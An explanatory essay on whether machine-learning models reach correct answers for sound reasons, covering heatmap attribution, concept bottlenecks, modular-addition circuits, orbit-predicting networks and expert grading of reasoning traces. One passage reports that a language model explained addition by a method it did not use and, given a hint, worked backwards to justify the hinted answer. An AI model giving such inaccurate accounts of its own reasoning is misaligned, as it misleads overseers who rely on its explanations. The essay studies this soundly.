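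Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that a heatmap over the diseased area of a medical image does not show that the model recognised the disease. If the heatmap highlights an infected lung, the model may have responded to the cloudiness a radiologist would look for, the outline of the heart, or a texture that came from the scanner. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, warns that a highlighted segment of a heart recording does not prove that an algorithm is following established knowledge of heart disease.

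Another review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, recommends checking heatmaps against the outlines that experts draw around lesions. This check would catch a model that relies on the wrong part of the image but miss one that relies on the wrong property of the lesion.

### Coloured digits and purple carrots

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives an example with handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, and in the test images that link is broken. A small network got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images. It called one zero a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The heatmap for this mistake highlights the zero, which is where a person would look too. Someone who didn't know about the training colours could not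 work out from the heatmap what had gone wrong.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes a similar fault in classifiers built from image generators. For the phrase "an orange carrot", the model's internal attention to the word "carrot" falls on the carrot in the picture. For "a purple carrot", it moves to an aubergine. The first result looks correct on its own, but the second shows that the model had found the carrot by its colour. The same kind of error occurred with shapes and materials.

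### The grey cube

Stammer and colleagues also built a larger test, CLEVR-Hans, named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. Its images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version has three classes:

| Class | Correct rule | Misleading property in training |
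|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images that keep the misleading property, and 750 test images that don't. In the test images, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere can be rubber or metal. A model that has learned the correct rules should do equally well on the validation and test images.

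An ordinary image network scored 99.55% with the misleading properties and 70.34% without them. The grey cube was its main difficulty, and the metal sphere caused little trouble. The heatmaps were too vague to show whether the network had learned the rules.

The researchers then tried to correct where the network looked. They gave it the true outlines of the relevant objects in every training image and penalised differences between its heatmap and those outlines. The new heatmaps picked out the relevant objects much more clearly, but accuracy on the test images rose only to 70.77%.

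Correcting the network with an outline around the large cube could not have trained it to ignore grey, because the grey and the cube occupy the same pixels. A network that identifies the class by a grey object in that position fully satisfies the correction. The husky classifier's reliance on snow was easier to diagnose because the snow and the animal were in different parts of the photograph.

To correct the property itself, Stammer and colleagues used a model with two stages. The first converts the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. The second classifies the scene from the table, so an importance method can give "grey" and "cube" separate scores. Without any correction, this model also learned to use the misleading properties. The researchers then trained it again with a penalty for differences between its importance scores and the properties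 named in the correct rules. These are the average accuracies over five training runs, including those for a larger version with seven classes, four of which have misleading properties:

| Model | Correction | Three classes, misleading properties present | Three classes, removed | Seven classes, present | Seven classes, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 99.55% | 70.34% | 96.09% | 84.50% |
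| Image network | Location | 99.69% | 70.77% | 96.08% | 89.26% |
| Two-stage model | None | 98.55% | 81.71% | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| Two-stage model | Concept | 100.00% | 91.31% | 98.76% | 94.96% |

With three classes, correcting the concepts raised accuracy on the test images by 9.6 percentage points, while correcting the location raised it by 0.4. Some of the remaining errors came from the first stage. When the researchers gave the second stage error-free tables, the corrected model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

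The seven-class results are less one-sided. Correcting the location gained 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.0 from correcting the concepts, although the image network had more room to improve. Stammer and colleagues suggest that grey was less misleading in this version because large grey cubes could appear by themselves in images of more classes. Correcting the location can evidently help a model that relies partly on the wrong objects. The concept correction also supplied more information, since it specified which properties mattered, and the first stage had already learned to name those properties from other labelled scenes.

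### Penalising the wrong reasons

This kind of correction builds on a training method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answers low probabilities. Ross and colleagues added a term that also makes the loss high when the model depends on features that a person has marked as irrelevant:

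L = − Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> ( A<sub>nd</sub> × ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> )² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

The first part is the ordinary loss, where y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if answer *k* is correct for case *n* and 0 if not, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives that answer. In the second part, A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if someone has marked feature *d* as irrelevant to case *n* and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the model's log probabilities change as that feature changes. The third part discourages large values of the model's parameters, θ. The two λs set how much the second and third parts count.

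Suppose λ<sub>1</sub> is 1,000, as in most of the experiments, and the gradient for one marked pixel is 0.2. That pixel adds 1,000 × 0.2², or 40, to the loss. Halving the gradient cuts this to 10. An unmarked pixel adds nothing to this part of the loss, however strongly the model depends on it.

The method works well when a model relies on the wrong feature. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network scored about 96% on the test images, matching the same kind of network on digits without squares. They also mixed flower measurements into breast cancer data, and the penalty stopped the network from depending on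 the flower measurements.

The method works much less well when a model uses the right features but applies the wrong rule to them. In the benefits office, both documents are relevant, so an official who marks only irrelevant features would mark neither. The middle part of the loss would be zero for both the correct rule and the lax one, so it would not change the training.

One way around this is to vary the marks from case to case. Under the regulations, a claimant who has neither document gains nothing by producing just one, whereas under the lax rule either one would be enough. Marking each document as irrelevant for those claimants would penalise the lax rule, but only an official who already knew how the documents combine would think to do this. The penalty might also miss the difference, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and a document is either present or absent.

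Ross and colleagues also propose a version for people who don't know which features are irrelevant. It trains a series of models, penalising each one for using the features that the earlier ones relied on most, and an expert chooses among them. With the grey squares, the second model avoided the fault. In the benefits office, however, the lax model uses the same two documents that the correct rule requires, so the second model would have to avoid both.

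In CLEVR-Hans, the penalty became useful for colour once colour was a separate feature. Stammer and colleagues applied it to the two-stage model with a single instruction, never to use grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the classes are the same size, the other two must have lost about 26 percentage points combined. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

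### Planting a cue

All of this assumes that a heatmap at least marks the right location. Researchers can test that by planting a cue in the training images, making sure that the model uses it, and checking whether the heatmap marks it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested five attribution methods using photographs of birds. They assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them, and then altered the images that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A network that scored over 95% on new images therefore had to be using the alteration. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its importance in the altered region. That region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The methods often found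 a watermark more easily when it was present than when the model was relying on its absence. When the alteration was a shift in hue, even a perfect heatmap would have shown only the region, without revealing that hue was the property that mattered.

Heatmaps are worse at showing which regions a model relies on when its reasoning is more complicated. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) found that heatmaps matched the true regions less well for models that rely on several objects than for models that rely on one.

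Some recent tests of heatmaps are more encouraging. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model whose training pictures of cars all had a small white square in one corner. It scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. On images with the square, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the square 96% of the time for a saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tested a model that told zebras from horses, with watermarks added to varying shares of its training images. When 25% of the images were watermarked, the watermark already ranked between second and third on average among twelve image segments. It had changed the model's accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so pooling many heatmaps revealed a fault that an accuracy check could easily have missed.

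A heatmap that marks a cue the model uses might have marked it even if the model didn't use it. *Feature salience*, which argued that importance scores mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, tested this with two groups of networks. The first group was trained on pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and the second on pictures in which half of each did. Only the first group learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. Its score fell from 92 to 79, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, when the watermark became equally common on both animals. The second group scored 89 in both cases.

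The heatmaps hardly differed between the two groups. In both, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. For the five methods tested, a network's group explained only 2% or 3% of the variation in this ratio. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Even so, the importance scores may not have been entirely false. A network given watermarked images of both animals may have to process the watermarks to identify the animal underneath. Watermarks had even more importance in networks trained without them, and those networks' scores did fall somewhat when watermarks appeared. The zebra study, which pooled its maps and used a different version of the method, did find that importance changed with training. A cue that a model relies on completely may also be easier to detect than one that is right 80% of the time.

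Heatmaps do even worse on some tasks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that heatmaps for AI-image detectors did no better than trivial alternatives. The paper limits this conclusion to its own task, since several heatmap methods have beaten a random baseline at object recognition. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a heatmap method before anyone relies on it, by training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the method finds that cue.

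### Naming the property

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, came closer to testing a property by editing it. They asked six models that accept images and text whether X-rays showed particular findings. They then used an image editor to remove each finding from the area where experts had marked it. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer after this edit, and gave its original answer when the editor altered the rest of the image instead.

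None of eleven existing attribution methods reliably found the marked area in the remaining 3,940 cases. The researchers scored each method by dividing the area its box shared with the experts' boxes by the total area that either covered. On the dataset where existing methods did best, the top one scored 39% by highlighting far too much of the image. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, scored 54% there, but on another dataset it scored 15% against 14% for its closest rival. MedFocus blacks out named parts of the body one at a time and reports the one that most affects the answer, such as "cardiac silhouette". A doctor can understand this more easily than a coloured blur, but it doesn't show whether the heart mattered because of its size, outline or brightness.

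A concept bottleneck model is designed to name the properties it uses. Its first stage scores concepts that people have chosen, such as "grey" or "metal", and its second stage uses those scores to reach an answer. The explanation can still be wrong if the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called concept leakage. For example, a model might score "metal" at 0.91 for scenes in one class and 0.94 for scenes in another, although the objects are equally metallic. The second stage can learn to use that difference, and a reader of the explanation will wrongly think the answer depended on metal.

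*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model scores 88%, the leakage is eight percentage points. This measure can miss leakage in a model that stays below the limit. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts, such as when the score for "metal" partly reflects whether an object is grey. It presents a design that greatly reduces leakage and is as accurate as models without named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists other weaknesses, including sensitivity to small changes in the input and unpredictable results when people correct a concept by hand.

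A study of pain in sheep, *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), found leakage visible in its model's explanations. The model was supposed to recognise the shape of a sheep's nose, but in twelve test images it labelled six of eleven nose regions "extended-V" when experts had labelled all eleven "shallow-U". All six were in images that the model classified as free of pain, and the wrong label counted in favour of that answer. The sample is tiny, and the researchers attribute the errors to a shortage of training examples, since severely affected animals are rare. They conclude that a concept bottleneck lets people inspect a model's reasoning but does not make that reasoning correct.

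Even if the concepts were accurate, they would not show how the model combines them. If an explanation gives high importance to both the large cube and the large cylinder in a scene from the first CLEVR-Hans class, the model may require both or accept either one, as with the two documents in the benefits office.

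## Evidence from inside networks: one answer, several procedures

Some researchers study how a trained network combines the properties it uses by examining its internal calculations. They can read every number inside the network, change one partway through a calculation and see how this affects the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this field and its main tool, the circuit, which describes a behaviour in terms of connected parts acting together across a network's layers. Researchers in the 1990s used another way to describe a procedure. They grouped the internal states of some networks and treated each network as a machine that moves from one group to another.

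A procedure found in this way can look strange because it fails to support the answer, like the clerk's belief that people without proof of address are liars, or because it supports the answer in a way nobody had thought of. Arithmetic and planetary motion are good subjects for telling unsound procedures from unfamiliar ones, because people already know the correct rules.

### Two ways to add on a clock

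If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again after the highest number. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to do modular addition with the numbers 0 to 58, which gives 3,481 possible sums. Many reached 100% accuracy on sums held back from training, but they did not all use the same procedure.

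Two of the procedures place each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the two numbers' angles. On a twelve-hour clock, neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The pizza procedure instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is again 1. Doubling works because the midpoint's direction is always either half the total angle or exactly opposite. Opposite directions differ by 180°, which doubles to a full turn and so doesn't change the answer. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a single line through the centre, and the areas nearest to each line look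 like slices of pizza.

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 390°, same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 390°, same as 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | 300° | None | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza procedure. The numbers 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, but 2 and 8 add up to 10 while 1 and 7 add up to 8, so the midpoint does not determine the answer.

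Each network gives every possible answer a score and returns the answer with the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for *c* as the answer to *a* + *b* is:

Clock: cos( *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) )

Pizza: |cos( *w*(*a* − *b*)/2 )| × cos( *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) )

For 10 + 3, the clock formula gives a score of 1.00 to the right answer and 0.87 to the nearest wrong answers. The pizza formula gives them 0.26 and 0.22. Both formulas score the right answer highest, but the pizza formula's margin is smaller, and it falls to zero when the two numbers being added are exactly opposite each other on the circle.

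No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, though some pairs come close. The networks handle these pairs by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network with six circles got 100% of the sums right, but only 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle.

The networks also have no direct way to double an angle. In a worked version of the procedure, Zhong and colleagues approximate cos 2*t* with |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|. For 10 + 3, this gives a direction of about 27° instead of 30°, which is still closest to 1 o'clock. The trained networks use more complicated approximations.

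### Unfamiliar but sound

Accuracy and input importance cannot distinguish a perfect clock network from a perfect pizza network. Suppose someone uses SHAP to explain a network's correct answer to a sum. The answer has a 1 in 59 chance when neither number or only one is known, and it is certain once both are known. Averaged over the two orders in which the numbers can be revealed, each number scores 29/59, or about 0.49, whichever procedure the network uses.

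Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two procedures by examining the networks' raw scores and internal points. After they isolated one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula only 75%. They also measured how the scores changed when they moved each number's point slightly. The pizza procedure averages the two points, so moving either should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

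The pizza procedure is unfamiliar but sound. Its geometry guarantees the right answer except when two numbers are opposite, and the extra circles handle pairs that are nearly opposite. With a single circle, it would be partly unsound, because the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair gives very weak support to any answer.

Nobody can yet give such a verdict on most of the networks in the study. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clear circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' procedures to later work. Most of the networks remain unexplained even though the correct rule fits on one line and some have only one layer, so the prospects for fully explaining how a large model works are modest.

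The design of a network affects which procedure it learns. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock adds angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, while the pizza only adds the points. Attention, the part of a language model that relates one word to another, makes multiplication possible. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and saw a sharp change from pizza to clock as it increased.

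Clock and pizza networks may use the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, one group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number, other groups respond at other spacings, and together they single out one answer. Whether two networks share a procedure depends on how detailed the description is, and the less detailed description is enough to explain why both networks are right.

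### How language models add

Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, so nobody chooses their method. They might memorise sums or learn the carrying method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most to arithmetic and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers. For example, one neuron mainly raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers gave it more than one label, including one for results between 4 and 6.

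A few rough heuristics can together give an exact answer. Suppose one rule narrows 36 + 59 down to between 88 and 97, and another finds that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. If the first rule gave a range of 80 to 89, the procedure would wrongly give 85. The procedure is sound as long as the range always contains the answer and is never more than ten numbers wide. A test on common sums could easily miss cases where the range doesn't meet these conditions.

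Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a procedure much like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which far stronger models have since surpassed. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the sum roughly while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

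Carrying justifies the answer 95, because six plus nine is fifteen, which makes the last digit 5, and three plus five plus the carried 1 is 9. The model's explanation was therefore sound, and the procedure it used seems to have been sound too, but they were different. An examiner who marked the explanation would have approved a procedure that the model had not used. This does little harm in an addition problem, but written reasoning can differ from the computation in worse ways. In the same study, a model that had received a hint about the answer to a hard problem sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer, which gives that answer no support even when the hint is right.

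Researchers check whether an internal step matters by changing it. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas. Anthropic's researchers replaced it with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than a correlation between a network's internal activity and its answers. But Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Understanding the circuit for a prompt of tens of words also took a few hours of work.

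Other shortcuts are harder to defend. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), models use separate rules of thumb for numbers and units when they compare quantities. The correct way to compare 900 metres with 2 kilometres is to convert one of them. A rule based only on the numbers would rank 900 metres higher, and a rule based only on the units would get this case right but would also put 2 kilometres above 3,000 metres. Unlike the two rules for addition, neither of these narrows down the answer so that the other can complete it, because a quantity's size depends on its number and unit together.

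### A model that predicts orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. His laws predicted their positions very well but did not explain why they move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and each planet, *F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If a planet were half as far away, the force on it would be four times as strong. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and much else that Kepler's laws do not cover.

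Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would not move.

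Vafa and colleagues then tested the network with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns something new and does not read its internals. They reasoned that someone who understands Newton's mechanics could quickly learn any simple quantity that depends on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They invented 100 such quantities, retrained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each, and compared its guesses on new cases with those of a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar guesses for very different physical situations and different guesses for nearly identical ones.

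They also retrained the network to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers applied the same program to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

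A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so positions alone don't determine the size of the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the retraining data. Within one system only the distance changes, so two examples should have been enough for a network that had learned the law. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each mass affects the motion, and the results were just as poor.

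This is strong evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits. The five formulas describe the network's guesses about force after retraining, and a search program will return some formula even if no simple one fits. The formulas therefore suggest that the guesses followed no simple law, rather than that the network contains five laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the question was only whether such models had made this leap so far, not whether they could.

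The same paper includes a result about the board game Othello that helps explain how a model can be accurate without understanding. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. But when the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew one with mistakes that allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently tracked enough of the board to choose legal moves, but that might not be enough to work out who has more pieces. Even so, the Othello transformer learned to predict which player was ahead with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one with no earlier training on the game, so an incomplete picture of the board can still be useful for other tasks.

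### Ellipses and forces

In the most direct reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A simple formula applied to its internal representation of an interval explained 86% of the variation in true position. Because the force depends on distance, a network that represented distances this inaccurately had little chance of working it out.

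Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step, and some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more robust. They predicted orbits more accurately than networks trained on symbols, but they still hadn't learned the force precisely.

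The last change limited how much of the past a network received as input. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where *G* times the sun's mass is 1, and someone records its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If no force acted on it, it would move by the same amount again, to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts this by 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, towards the sun, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the planet's next position to three decimal places.

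A network that sees a hundred positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. To find out which method the networks were using, Liu and colleagues checked how well a simple formula could read the force, or the measurements of the ellipse, from the numbers inside them. A score of 1 means perfectly:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
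| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that received more positions also made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore favor one that represents ellipses over one that represents Newton's force.

A single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows an ellipse, so a forecast made by extending that curve is justified. In the companion post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a flying ball without solving Newton's equations, and concludes that several models of the world may fit the same facts equally well. He accepts that the geometric method fails for chaotic motion, which Newton's laws cover. The paper is stricter than the post, treating accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a model of the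 world. It speculates that only a network that has found the underlying mechanism could cope with situations very unlike its training data, but its experiments did not test that.

The reply has other limits. The new networks were given one planet at a time around a sun whose mass never changed, a much simpler problem than the original. The scores in the table show that the force or the ellipse can be read from the network, but they do not prove that the network uses it to make predictions. Liu writes that the original network learned Kepler's laws, but the evidence of ellipses comes from the new networks with ordinary coordinates.

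In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues tried adding physics to the training of networks that still predict orbits symbol by symbol, in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. In one version, the network also had to estimate the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error in predicted position from 0.86 to 0.14, and every run improved. But when they gave the networks the velocities and masses as inputs, the extra task helped in only three of five runs.

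Force predictions improved less. Christou and colleagues retrained their networks on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how closely the predicted directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ordinary network scored 0.34. One that recorded positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its internal representation of each planet would change, scored 0.54. This is still poor, because the force always points at the star and the network has the star's position. The comparison also uses only one training run per network.

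They also found that accuracy and physical consistency do not always improve together. Of the six versions in their main comparison, the most accurate had a forecast error of 0.06, but the angular momentum of its predicted planets drifted more than in a version with an error of 0.20.

Networks sometimes arrive at textbook methods. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation after the researchers built his laws of motion into its design. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring, calculated the next state with the matrix exponential, a standard tool in physics. So the orbit study does not show that networks generally don't use known laws.

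### When several explanations fit

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which procedure a network is using. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) casts doubt on that. It tested two approaches. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. The other is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network whose internal states match its steps. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network when the researchers changed its internal states.

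Suppose a network in the benefits office contains one unit that switches on whenever proof of address is missing and causes a refusal. One researcher labels the unit "condition not met" and another labels it "claimant is lying". Both labels fit every claim and every experiment in which someone switches the unit on or off by hand. Yet the network's reasoning is sound under the first label, like a good official's, and unsound under the second, like the clerk's. We could test the clerk's reasoning by having someone vouch for a claimant's honesty and seeing whether he pays her. The network's only inputs are the two documents, so it can't be tested this way, and there may be no fact about which label is right.

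*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the pragmatic answer that an explanation need not be the only one if it predicts what a network will do or lets people change its behaviour as they intend. This works well when every explanation that fits is sound. A clock network is equally trustworthy whether someone describes it as adding angles or as combining approximate remainders. If one explanation is sound and another is not, a user has to look for an input on which they predict different answers, which amounts to building a dedicated test set. For a network that is right on every possible input, no such input exists. The choice between explanations then matters only if someone plans to retrain the network or reuse part of it.

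The other answer is to require an explanation to pass several tests. Zhong and colleagues did this when they compared raw scores, the effects of moving points and the results of isolating circles, all of which favoured the pizza algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* compares several candidate explanations, including the correct rule. An explanation that fits better than its rivals has stronger support than one that has only been shown to fit. The paper measures how well each candidate predicts the model's answers, and how well each matches the model when the researchers intervene on its internal states.

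Such a comparison can include only explanations someone has thought of. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe needs a candidate theory to test, and Liu and colleagues say the same about reading quantities from a network. The clock formula explained 75% of the variation in the isolated scores of a network that used the pizza procedure. Before anyone had described the pizza procedure, a researcher could easily have concluded that this network used the clock procedure with a little noise.

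## Expert grading of the reasoning that language models write

Researchers had to analyze the internals of a small network to find the pizza procedure. A language model's reasons seem easier to examine, because the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Experts can read this text, called a reasoning trace, and grade each step.

### Four routes from a false step to a right answer

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12 and correctly answers 12. Advani points out that it should have multiplied by 0.15. The multiplication is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. The first error makes the result 4 too high and the second lowers it by 4, so they cancel.

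Two unrelated mistakes would rarely cancel out so exactly. If a model really wrote these lines, it more likely got the 12 from somewhere else, perhaps a similar question in its training data. A model that recalls an answer can be right even if its working contains mistakes.

Sometimes an error in the reasoning does not affect the answer. If a model is asked whether 15% of 80 is less than 20 and mistakenly multiplies 80 by 0.2, it gets 16 instead of 12 but still correctly answers yes. A model can also repair a mistake, for example by writing 0.2, correcting it to 0.15 a line later, and redoing the calculation.

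Some of these false steps damage the argument much less than others. A reader who crosses out a repaired mistake still has a good argument. In the "less than 20" question, a small change fixes the reasoning, because 15% of 80 must be less than 20% of 80, which is 16. But crossing out both errors in Advani's example leaves no argument. Counting false steps will therefore overstate how often a model has no good argument for a correct answer.

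### Physics solutions with a false step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted these cases separately. They took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and kept those that need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time, each solved 79 questions in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions with no deliberately planted errors.

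Experts gave each solution one label for whether its final answer was correct and another for its first false step. A false statement about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the model's own earlier steps counted as an error, even if the model later corrected it. Leaving out a proof or abandoning an approach did not count, as long as the model wrote nothing false in doing so.

| Solution | Number |
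|---|---|
| Correct answer, no false step | 130 |
| Correct answer, false step repaired or in an exploratory branch | 8 |
| Correct answer, false claim about a side issue | 7 |
| Correct answer, slip in a calculation that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| Correct answer, no valid argument for it | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |

So 24 of the 154 correct answers, or 16%, came with a false step, but only two, or about 1%, lacked a valid argument.

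One of the harmless slips did cancel out. The model put the same unwanted factor into two similar parts of the calculation, and because the factor's square is 1, it vanished when the model combined them. In another solution, the model misdescribed the phase of a wave (the position of its peaks and troughs) after it passed through a slab of material, but the model only had to find the wave's amplitude, or strength. In a third, the model claimed that a matrix had rank 1, but several steps later it worked out the correct rank and used that.

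The two answers without a valid argument were correct by luck. One question asked which property of a violin model changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the resonance frequency in the answer goes up or down. The language model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. Like Smith's belief in Gettier's example, the answer was correct because of a fact its argument didn't use.

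The other question was how many values in a certain physical spectrum lie below 14. The model's answer was three, counting zero and one pair of identical values, on the grounds that every value except zero occurs exactly twice. The two values in that pair are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. With a cutoff of 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but treating the pair as identical could only have given one or three.

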